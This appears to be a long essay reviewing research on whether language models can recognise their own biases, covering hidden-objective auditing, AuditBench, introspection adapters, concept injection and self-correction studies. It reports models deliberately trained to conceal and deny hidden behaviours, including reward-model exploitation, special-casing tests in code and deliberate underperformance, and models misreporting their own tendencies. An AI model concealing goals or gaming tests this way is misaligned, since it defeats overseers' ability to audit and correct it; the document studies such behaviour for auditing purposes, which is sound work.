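None of these models had been taught to hide anything. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained one that was. It exploits the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and conceals that it does so. Three of four teams of human investigators identified its objective. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked with an open reconstruction of this model. They describe it as having dozens of related behaviours that all serve one hidden goal, and as having been trained further to suppress any disclosure.

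Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection, *AuditBench*, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. A model from the second half that reports its behaviour may just be recalling those documents, so only the first half could have discovered anything from examples.

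At this stage, the models often confessed readily when asked. To stop this, Sheshadri and colleagues collected prompts that drew out confessions, had another model rewrite the answers to reveal nothing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, which suppressed confessions more effectively. They combined two ways of training each of 14 behaviours with two ways of training the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

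Once a model has had this training, its denials are very weak evidence of what it can detect in itself. It would deny having a quirk whether it had no information about the quirk or had the information and had learned not to give it. The surveys on the bias blind spot left a similar doubt about people.

The earlier confessions show only that information about the hidden behaviours could reach the models' answers before the silencing, though Sheshadri and colleagues take them as a sign that the models were aware of having those behaviours. The information probably survived the silencing, because the researchers added new weights and left the ones that held the behaviour unchanged. It is less clear whether the model could still use the information to answer a question about itself.

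Even a model that hasn't been trained to hide a bias can deny having it just by repeating a stock answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, point out that developers train assistants at length to have a certain character. When asked about itself, such a model tends to repeat stock claims such as "I am helpful and harmless".

### How an introspection adapter works

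When a model doesn't report a bias, researchers can test whether it has information about the bias by trying to elicit it. Shenoy and colleagues do this with an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to a trained model and later remove.

They first fine-tuned 682 copies of one base model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments, to give each copy a different known behaviour. The copies fall into eight categories, though the main adapter used only six of the categories. One copy mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and a third always recommends the cheapest home. For each copy, they then paired general questions about its behaviour with a correct first-person answer, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

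They then train a single adapter on all the copies. They attach it to a copy, ask a question, adjust the adapter so that the correct description becomes more likely, and repeat this across the other copies. The copies themselves don't change. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the change that fine-tuning made to copy i, and A the adapter, the answer comes from

M + Δᵢ + A.

M and A are the same for every copy. When two copies get the same question, only Δᵢ can make their answers differ, so the adapter has to learn to turn Δᵢ into words.

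In a second round, the researchers attach the adapter to copies held back from the first round. A language model grades the resulting reports from 1 to 10, and the researchers train the adapter to produce accurate reports rather than inaccurate ones. They can then attach it to a model whose behaviour they don't know and ask the same kinds of questions.

### What the adapters brought out

On AuditBench, an AI investigator questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any is right. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time with an introspection adapter and 53 percent with the next-best tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for a tool that has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. They report 35.5 percent for an investigator that can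 only chat. With an adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once.

Shenoy and colleagues also put 100 general questions to the model that exploits reward models. It reported 2 of its 52 behaviours without an adapter and 16 with one. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalising from the others. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose of all these behaviours. This may be because the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour for each copy of a model.

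An agent that knew only those 16 behaviours would have no particular reason to look for the other 36. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position when they had counted the goblins but hadn't yet found the reward that favoured goblins. If the agent knew the goal, it could work out where else to look.

Shenoy and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters. Without an adapter, each model reported its implanted behaviour less than 10 percent of the time, and the larger models were no more likely to report it than the smallest. With an adapter, the rate rose to 37.7 percent for the smallest model and 77.3 percent for the largest.

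Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap between this result and the model that called itself a risk-taker every time. Bozoukov and colleagues asked "risk or safety?", and Plunkett and colleagues listed the five attributes that mattered. In both cases the questioner had already identified where the model was biased, and the model only had to say which way it leaned and how far. Shenoy and colleagues asked more open questions, such as whether the model had "any unusual characteristics", so it had to pick out the quirk from everything else it does. The models and quirks differed too, so the questions may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent looking for its own bias would have to work out for itself what to suspect, without a narrow question to point it there.

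### Quirks that were there from the start

In their main experiments, Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter first and then applied it to a model with a behaviour that the base model lacked. They also reversed this order for two behaviours from AuditBench. One was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The other was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a complete solution.

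When the behaviour came after the adapter was trained, models reported it 22 percent of the time in one case and 26 percent in the other. For comparison, the researchers took a model that already had the behaviour, gave copies of it various other quirks, and trained a new adapter to report those quirks. When they attached this adapter to the original model, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent.

The formula above suggests why. In the first case, the hidden behaviour q is part of the change Δ, which the adapter has learned to put into words. In the second, q is part of M, so every copy has it and it can't help the adapter tell one copy from another. Astronomers who compared their timings with one another similarly couldn't detect an error they all shared.

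The adapter's training also favoured ignoring q, because the correct answer was always some other quirk and mentioning q would have counted as a mistake. The drop may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to detect a bias that has always been there. Its size is also uncertain, because there were only two behaviours.

Shenoy and colleagues were more surprised that the rates didn't fall to zero, since neither model had ever admitted its behaviour without an adapter, even under pressure. The result is encouraging, but a model with an adapter can also name a behaviour by chance. Testing the models without an adapter doesn't show how often a model with one would report these behaviours when it lacks them.

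If the drop is real, the lower figures are more relevant to most of a model's biases. A habit such as overusing "nuanced" is already in the model when its developers release it, and every copy that anyone fine-tunes is likely to start with it. People who have had a bias all their lives are in a similar position, because they have no earlier self without it to compare themselves with.

### Confident inventions

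Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. To see how bad this is, Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an adapter on seven Qwen3 models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked 100 questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right.

The hit rate ranged from 100 percent to zero and was hard to predict. The adapter always found a quirk for slipping French phrases into English answers, but never found one for answering entirely in French after a hidden trigger. When the researchers changed only the technical settings used to implant the first quirk, the hit rate fell from near-perfect to almost zero. As in Atkinson and colleagues' experiments, whether a model could report a quirk depended on how training had stored it.

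When the adapter missed a quirk, it still gave an answer rather than reporting that it had found nothing. For the quirk of switching to French, at least 99 percent of answers confidently described some other behaviour.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose an alternative called SAR, which trains a separate adapter for each model. They run the model on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary data, and calculate the average difference in its activations. The adapter then keeps that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. SAR's average hit rate was 66 percent, compared with 39 percent for the introspection adapter, and it found every hidden behaviour at least some of the time. By their automatic grading, inventions fell from 59 to 29 percent of all answers. Independent human-style checks of that grading suggest a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

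Since SAR uses the fine-tuning data, its reports might only paraphrase that data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR at several points while a model was learning to switch to French. The hit rate was at most 8 percent before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and above 50 percent once it had. If the reports only paraphrased the data, the hit rate should have been the same throughout.

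Models sometimes report behaviours they don't have, which limits how much anyone can learn from one report. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to underperform on purpose. With an adapter, these models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of answers, but models with other hidden behaviours also did so in 15.8 percent. Someone who started with even odds that a model underperforms on purpose should raise the probability to 33.0 / (33.0 + 15.8), or about 68 percent, after a single claim. That is enough to justify suspicion, and the next step would be to check the claim against the model's behaviour.

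### Whose discovery is it?

In the abstract of their conference paper, Shenoy and colleagues write that the adapter produces "faithful introspection". They are more careful in the full paper, where they decline to claim introspection in the strict sense, which requires privileged access. (Whether models have such access is a separate question.)

The best argument for crediting the model is that the adapter adds little information. Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter on a 14-billion-parameter model with one fixed vector at a single layer, and the model still reported its quirks 2.38 times as often as it did unaided. Because the vector is the same for every copy of the model, it can't contain a description of each copy's quirk. The information must already be in the model, and the adapter helps the model report it.

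But someone can have information without having discovered it. An X-ray reveals a fracture that was in the patient's arm all along, and it's usually the doctor who discovers it. An astronomer who measured his timing error with Rogers's moving wire also relied on a device someone else had built, yet he discovered his own error, because he could read the record himself and subtract 0.2 seconds the next night.

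A model with an adapter describes its quirk to an auditor. When the auditor removes the adapter, the model goes back to denying the quirk or not mentioning it, and its behaviour is unchanged. In that case, the auditor has discovered the bias. The model would have a stronger claim to the discovery if it kept the adapter and used its reports to correct its answers, but these experiments measured only what the models said.

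## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

A model can describe itself correctly without any inside information, by describing what a typical chatbot would do. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who hadn't read the job applicant's file, gave much the same reasons as the women who had. Privileged access is information a model has about itself that no outside observer could get from the same evidence. To show that it has such access, a model has to describe itself better than an outsider can.

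### A contest between two models

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tests this by having two models predict the behaviour of one of them. In one task, a model has to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, it has to say what the second character of its response to that prompt would be, and the right answer is "o". The question is about a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical framing and just continue the list.

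Before fine-tuning, models were bad at predicting their own behaviour. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, it was right 49.4 percent of the time on sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

That improvement could have come entirely from the examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained everything useful, the more capable model should have predicted more accurately. But when Meta's Llama 70B and the generally more capable GPT-4o both predicted Llama's behaviour, Llama's accuracy was 17 percentage points higher. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour, and its predictions changed to match, although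 no example had described the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself. If so, it works out internally that it would say "Togo" and then reads off the second letter, which GPT-4o can't do for Llama. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that this would be privileged access. But for introspection the paper also requires, much as Lindsey does, that the model represent something about its own states, such as that it is guessing, and a simulation needn't do that.

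Simulation is a poor way to find a bias, because the simulated answer is biased too. The models' advantage was also limited to short answers. They struggled to predict features of longer outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks.

### A rival that is nearly a twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. Llama may predict its own behavior well because the model making the prediction resembles the model being predicted. If your identical twin could predict your restaurant order as well as you can, your success would show little about your access to your own mind.

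Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins among their 21 open models, such as copies of one model that started training from different random numbers. They did no fine-tuning. They also chose subjects in which researchers can measure a model's knowledge without asking it anything. Take two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model's direct preference for the first is

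log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each sentence. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match its near-twin's.

On 294 pairs of sentences that the models disagreed on, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models had more room to differ because there was no right answer to agree on.

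The models could follow the questions, since most judged grammar accurately when asked. Those judgements evidently didn't draw on the models' own probabilities in particular. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

A much simpler outsider can match a model's apparent self-knowledge, which weakens the evidence for it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers calculated from the model's own activations. A basic classifier using only the input, before any of the model's layers had processed it, predicted the labels at least as well. When the labels were no longer connected to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

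### Asking models how they behave

Someone worried about bias wants to know about broader tendencies than the second letter of a model's answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations of tendencies such as demographic bias, giving in to a user who is wrong, cheating for a higher score, lying under pressure and breaking company policy for an insistent customer. They tested twelve models from six companies, counting the three largest twice because they ran each one with and without step-by-step reasoning.

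To measure how readily a model gives in, for example, the researchers asked it 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it answered correctly, the user insisted that another option was right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandoned. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and scored it by the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. They used 34 subjects to settle the details of the method and kept the other 23 for the final test.

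This score is high when a model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if the predicted rates are wrong. Suppose a model gives in on 40 percent of questions in law, 50 percent in physics and 60 percent in history. If it predicts 10, 20 and 30 percent, it gets a perfect correlation of 1, although every prediction is 30 points too low. If it predicts zero for every subject, it scores zero because its predictions don't distinguish between subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted zero for every subject in this evaluation.

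| What the predictor had to go on | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' self-reports) |
| The model's measured record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (another model with the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' self-predictions) |

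These are averages over models and evaluations. Given only a description, models could barely predict where they would behave badly. Seeing the exact items improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general". The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, and the uncertainty allows an advantage of at most about 0.03 for the question about the model itself.

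The 0.35 exaggerates how much better outsiders are, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of their noise. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison. They checked each model's answers about which questions it would give in on against its own behaviour and then against each other model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the others', so a model's answers about itself described other models almost as well.

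Even a model's own record was no more useful to it than to another model. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted another model's behaviour from that model's record better than the model itself did from the same record. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the behaviour of the model in question.

### Was there anything to know?

If all models behaved alike, a description of AI in general would also be a perfect self-description, and no model could do better than an outsider. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how far this is true of each evaluation. Let r be the correlation between one model's rates and the average rates of the others, and let c be the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured rates. The share of reliable variation that belongs to the model alone is then

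1 − (r/c)².

For example, if r is 0.45 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. The share was only about 0.04 in the evaluation of factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 where models had to follow a company's policy, but there a model saw only the start of a long interaction, so its poor predictions may partly reflect how hard such interactions are to forecast.

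The evaluation of demographic bias avoids that problem, and it also had one of the largest shares. It resembles Arcuschin and colleagues' paired loan applications. Models make decisions about loans, jobs and parole for people who differ in age, sex and race, and the researchers measure how far each group's approval rate differs from that of a 40-year-old white man. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict these gaps from a description, the average correlation was −0.11. It rose to 0.26 with the exact items. The models had biases of their own to report, but asking about "you" worked no better than asking about AI agents in general, which also gave a correlation of 0.26.

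One result is a small sign that a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. The researchers statistically removed the part of each model's behaviour that the other models' average behaviour could predict. Self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the remainder, mostly because of demographic bias and giving in to users. Some of that correlation could be self-knowledge. But a model may also sometimes read an item more perceptively than the other models' average behaviour would suggest, which would help it predict any model.

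### The flattering first person

Models did predict different rates when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted lower rates for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the evaluation and by 9 points when they had the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

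This looks like the bias blind spot in people, but here the researchers could check the ratings against behaviour. When models were asked directly about themselves, their ratings averaged 19 points below the measured rates. Asking them about AI agents in general removed most of that error, so it is a better way to find out how a model misbehaves.

The models might know their own rates and avoid stating them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Each respondent sees a list of behaviours and says only how many apply, so the answer doesn't reveal which ones. Researchers add the embarrassing behaviour to some of the lists. If the average count is 2.0 without it and 2.3 with it, about 30 percent of respondents have admitted to it.

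Six of the smaller models took this test on four evaluations, and the rates it revealed had a correlation of 0.00 with their behaviour. Simple embarrassment is therefore unlikely to explain the poor predictions, though Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### Larger models and further training

Blandfort and Pawar compared the smaller models with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the four evaluations that don't involve long interactions. The larger models' direct self-reports were better by only 0.02, though the 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, doesn't rule out a useful improvement. But where larger models did predict better, they predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests a better understanding of AI systems in general. The tests date from June to August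 2026 and don't cover models released since.

The researchers trained four models on their own records to predict their tendency to say yes. On some questionnaire items "yes" affirms a behaviour, and on others "no" does. A model that affirms the behaviour on 80 percent of the first kind and 50 percent of the second has a gap of 30 points. That gap is a bias whatever the behaviour is, because the wording shouldn't affect the answer.

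After training, all four models predicted their own gaps better on topics that the training had left out. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved most, from a correlation of −0.17 to about 0.72. However, the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 27 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A model trained this way learns to describe how it behaved before the training. One round was nearly enough for Gemma. For a model that changed more, developers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change the behaviour again.

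The training also didn't give the models a general ability to describe themselves. It didn't consistently improve their results on the other evaluations, so a developer who trained a model to report one bias couldn't assume it would report other biases.

### Knowing what one knows

A model can also understate what it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models about facts tied to specific dates, such as US inflation in June 2023. In one conversation, a model picked a value from a few options. In another, it picked both a value and a statement that it knew the answer or was guessing. GPT-5 was right on 76 percent of the facts but claimed to know only 38 percent.

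These two figures cover different sets of facts. The 76 percent leaves out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, while the 38 percent includes them. On the same 1,340 facts, the published results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45 percent. Some of its right answers must also have been lucky, since random choices would be right about 27 percent of the time. If GPT-5 guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew

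(0.76 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.67,

or about 67 percent of the facts. It still knew considerably more than it claimed.

The claims were informative. GPT-5 was right on 95 percent of the facts it claimed to know and 61 percent of those it said it didn't. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5 knows roughly when its training data ends, which an outsider can look up. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the difference shrank to 18 points. It was 39 points for GPT-4o, the weaker model, which was therefore better at judging which facts it knew.

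GPT-5 underrated itself most on share prices, where it was right 59 percent of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5 percent of the time. One would expect this if the model had judged its own knowledge from a general idea of what chatbots remember, since few people would expect a chatbot to recall Intel's closing price in January 2021. Qian and colleagues didn't ask an outsider to guess which facts GPT-5 knew, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

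GPT-5's claims also changed with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked it for a prediction and told it to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy barely moved, from 76 to 75 percent. Two small Qwen models made the opposite mistake, claiming to know roughly 70 percent of the facts when their answers were only slightly better than chance. Because models err in both directions, adding or subtracting a standard amount can't correct their self-reports.

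### Noticing a planted thought

A model might have better access to what is happening inside it as it answers than to its habits or knowledge. Normally nobody can check a model's report of a passing thought. Lindsey made this possible by planting the thought, a method he calls concept injection.

To plant the idea of volcanoes, he first recorded a model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about volcanoes". From these he subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a steering vector, v, for volcanoes. He then explained to the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one. While it answered, he added a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer, changing them to

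h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed a thought, named the right concept, and reported noticing it before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

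A positive report from such a detector is strong evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing is there. Likewise, people who look inward for a bias and find nothing have only weak evidence that they don't have it.

An injection might make a model answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no. The injections didn't make the model answer yes more often. He takes the results as evidence of a real but unreliable awareness of internal states.

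### What does the model notice?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two very large open models and 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3 235B reported an injected thought in 54 percent of its coherent answers. But it named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. It named a wrong one 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those answers were "apple".

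If the model could sense what the thought was about, its mistakes should have included near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald think that it notices only that something is unusual and then guesses, and that it gets the concept right when the injection makes it say the word. Two further results fit this. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, it still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones, as if the injection took time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

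Even the evidence for detection is less clear than it looks. At one of the better settings, Qwen also said in 29 percent of its answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it said yes to an absurd question about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the effect real because, at the better settings, the model reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these other answers.

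Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, disagree about the content. They injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded in the final layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

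With the document, the model's responses also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the nine concepts were equally common. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that a general sense of disturbance couldn't produce this. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the method doesn't distinguish recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it after an injection.

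*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether models are detecting an injection at all. It adds trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, without any injection into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B did well on Lindsey's original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Given a choice between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and nothing, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. Their reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

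These results don't settle what Claude can do. Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence word for word and also name a concept he had injected while they read it, so they don't simply confuse injected concepts with text. Outsiders can't run the stricter test on those models because only Anthropic can inject concepts into them.

Researchers have also begun to look for the parts of a model that detect injected concepts. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model where it was. Some attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, influenced whether the model reported an injection at all, while other heads distinguished the ten places. Noticing an injection and locating it therefore seem to depend partly on different mechanisms, much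 as noticing and naming do in Lederman and Mahowald's experiments.

If models detect only irregularities in their own activity, they are poorly equipped to find a bias that training gave them, because that bias is part of their usual activity and doesn't stand out from it as an injected thought does.

### A present state and a lasting tendency

Even a model that could report all of its present states accurately might not find its biases. The effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, for instance, is an average over many applications of

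P(approve, minority religion) − P(approve, other version).

When the model reads an application, it computes only one of these two probabilities. The other is for an application it isn't reading, so even perfect access to its current activations wouldn't reveal the difference between them. It might detect that its activations represent the applicant's religion, but so would the activations of any model that had read the form carefully.

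Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar explanation for their results. Before a model answers a prompt, its activations contain information about the answer, and fine-tuning only has to connect that information to a report. But a rate across many situations follows from the weights as a whole, and the model may not represent it in any single computation. Training could then teach the rate only as a memorised fact, which wouldn't help with other behaviours.

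Their best evidence comes from repeating Binder and colleagues' training. The training raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its broader tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The pattern was similar for three other models, so learning to predict single responses evidently doesn't teach a model much about its broader tendencies.

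The explanation is still a hypothesis, as Blandfort and Pawar say, and one of their results fits it poorly. Seeing the exact test items gave a model no advantage over a general theory of AI, even though it should have been able to work out its answer to each item. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that random variation in a model's answers interferes, or that models can simulate themselves but don't unless made to. Researchers could test the second idea by having a model write out its answer to each item before predicting its rate. A more direct test would be to search an open model's activations for its own rates.

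Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is another difficulty, because their models gave fairly accurate reports of preferences that governed thousands of choices. I think the two results are compatible if some tendencies are present in each choice and others exist only across many choices. Macbeth's dislike of large floor areas enters into every choice he makes between condos, so a model could represent it each time it chooses for him. The push towards risk that Wang and colleagues found was also present whatever the model was reading. In contrast, the rate at which a model gives in on law questions is only a count over its answers, like the rise in OpenAI's goblins, and doesn't enter into any one of them.

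On this view, a model has the best chance of reporting a bias that is a factor in each of its judgements. It would still have to recognise that factor as a bias. A model that reports giving floor area a weight of −50 has described a preference, but its activations may contain nothing that marks the preference as a mistake.

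## Can a model catch the errors in its own answers?

A model that can't describe its tendencies might still notice that a particular answer is wrong. If it noticed enough wrong answers, it could look for what they have in common. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows no hesitation that could alert it to the error. A model may also miss a mistake in its own text that it would point out in someone else's. Showing the model its answer as if another person had written it might help it catch that kind of mistake, but can't do much about errors it makes every time.

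### Confidence and consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right before they answered it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and a model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. When the researchers asked untrained models for a percentage, the replies had a correlation of only 0.04 with their real accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, on categories of question that the training had left out. (Part of the gain may come from the change of method, because after training the researchers read the prediction from the model's activations and no longer asked for a number.)

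The models had mostly learned to track something other than accuracy. Output consistency is how concentrated an agent's answers are when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. For a question with M options, to which the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Yax and colleagues define it as

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

H is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are. It equals log M when the model is equally likely to choose any of the M options, and the consistency is then 0. If the model always chooses the same option, H is 0 and the consistency is 1.

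Suppose a model picks the right option 2 percent of the time, one wrong option 96 percent, and each of the other two 1 percent. Its accuracy is 0.02. Using natural logarithms, H is about 0.21 and log 4 is about 1.39, so its consistency is 1 − 0.21/1.39, or about 0.85. If the 2 and 96 percent were swapped, its accuracy would be 0.96 but its consistency would still be 0.85, because the formula doesn't depend on which option is right. If on another question the model picked the right option 40 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent, its consistency would be only 0.04. A model that judged its answers by consistency would therefore be far more confident on the question it nearly always gets wrong than on the one it gets right 40 percent of the time.

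The trained models made the mistake of treating consistency as a sign of accuracy. After training on other medical subjects, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its accuracy on questions about eyes, skin and physiology. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with the consistency of its answers. The correlation with accuracy was high because a competent model is usually consistent when it is right. But the model never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate for random guessing. On many questions it did worse than that because it kept choosing the same wrong option, and for many of these its predictions were far too high.

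Arithmetic was an exception, where the same model's predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Easy multiplication was left out of training, but the training included harder multiplication and easy addition, so the model had in effect learned how well it does on problems of this kind. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models questions on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. In general, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the prediction came to consistency.

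The researchers describe two ways a model can know itself. It can register how settled its answer is, which it can do for any question, or it can learn its record on a subject, much as an observer could. Only the record can reveal an error that the model makes every time, and in this experiment the record came from people who had the answer key. A weather forecaster who compares forecasts with rainfall also relies on outside information to find such errors.

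Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is the best guide a model has without such a record. But the model learned from text that contains both true and false statements, and it may repeat both equally consistently. Similarly, the kitchen scale seemed trustworthy because its readings matched closely. People may also rely on consistency. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they perceive follows their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

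The experiment doesn't rule out a better signal. Reading from the middle of the network instead of the end gave worse predictions (a correlation of 0.55), and these still followed consistency on most subjects. But the models were small and answered without reasoning step by step. A larger model that worked through a problem might find a contradiction that made it doubt a settled answer.

### The same mistake in two places

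When a model fails to correct a mistake, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. The model objects and gives the right answer. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui starts the model's own reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. The model ends its reply there without correcting the mistake.

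Tsui measures the difference with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B went on to reach the right answer 65.2 percent of the time when the error came from the user, but 1.9 percent of the time when the error was in its own text. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and notes that it resembles the bias blind spot in people. Its size is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, which for Llama 3.1 8B is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97 percent. Across 14 models that answer without first writing out long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent.

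| Type of problem | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's text | Error in the model's text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% right | 50% right | 96% right |
| School mathematics problems | 88% right | 18% right | 80% right |
| Harder mathematics, with errors from real model answers | 62% right | 20% right | 50% right |

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removes most of the difference, as the last column shows, reducing the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though generally less well. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct these errors. Every answer in the test was wrong, though, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

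The models varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected nearly all the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected almost none. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

### Finished answers make poor lessons

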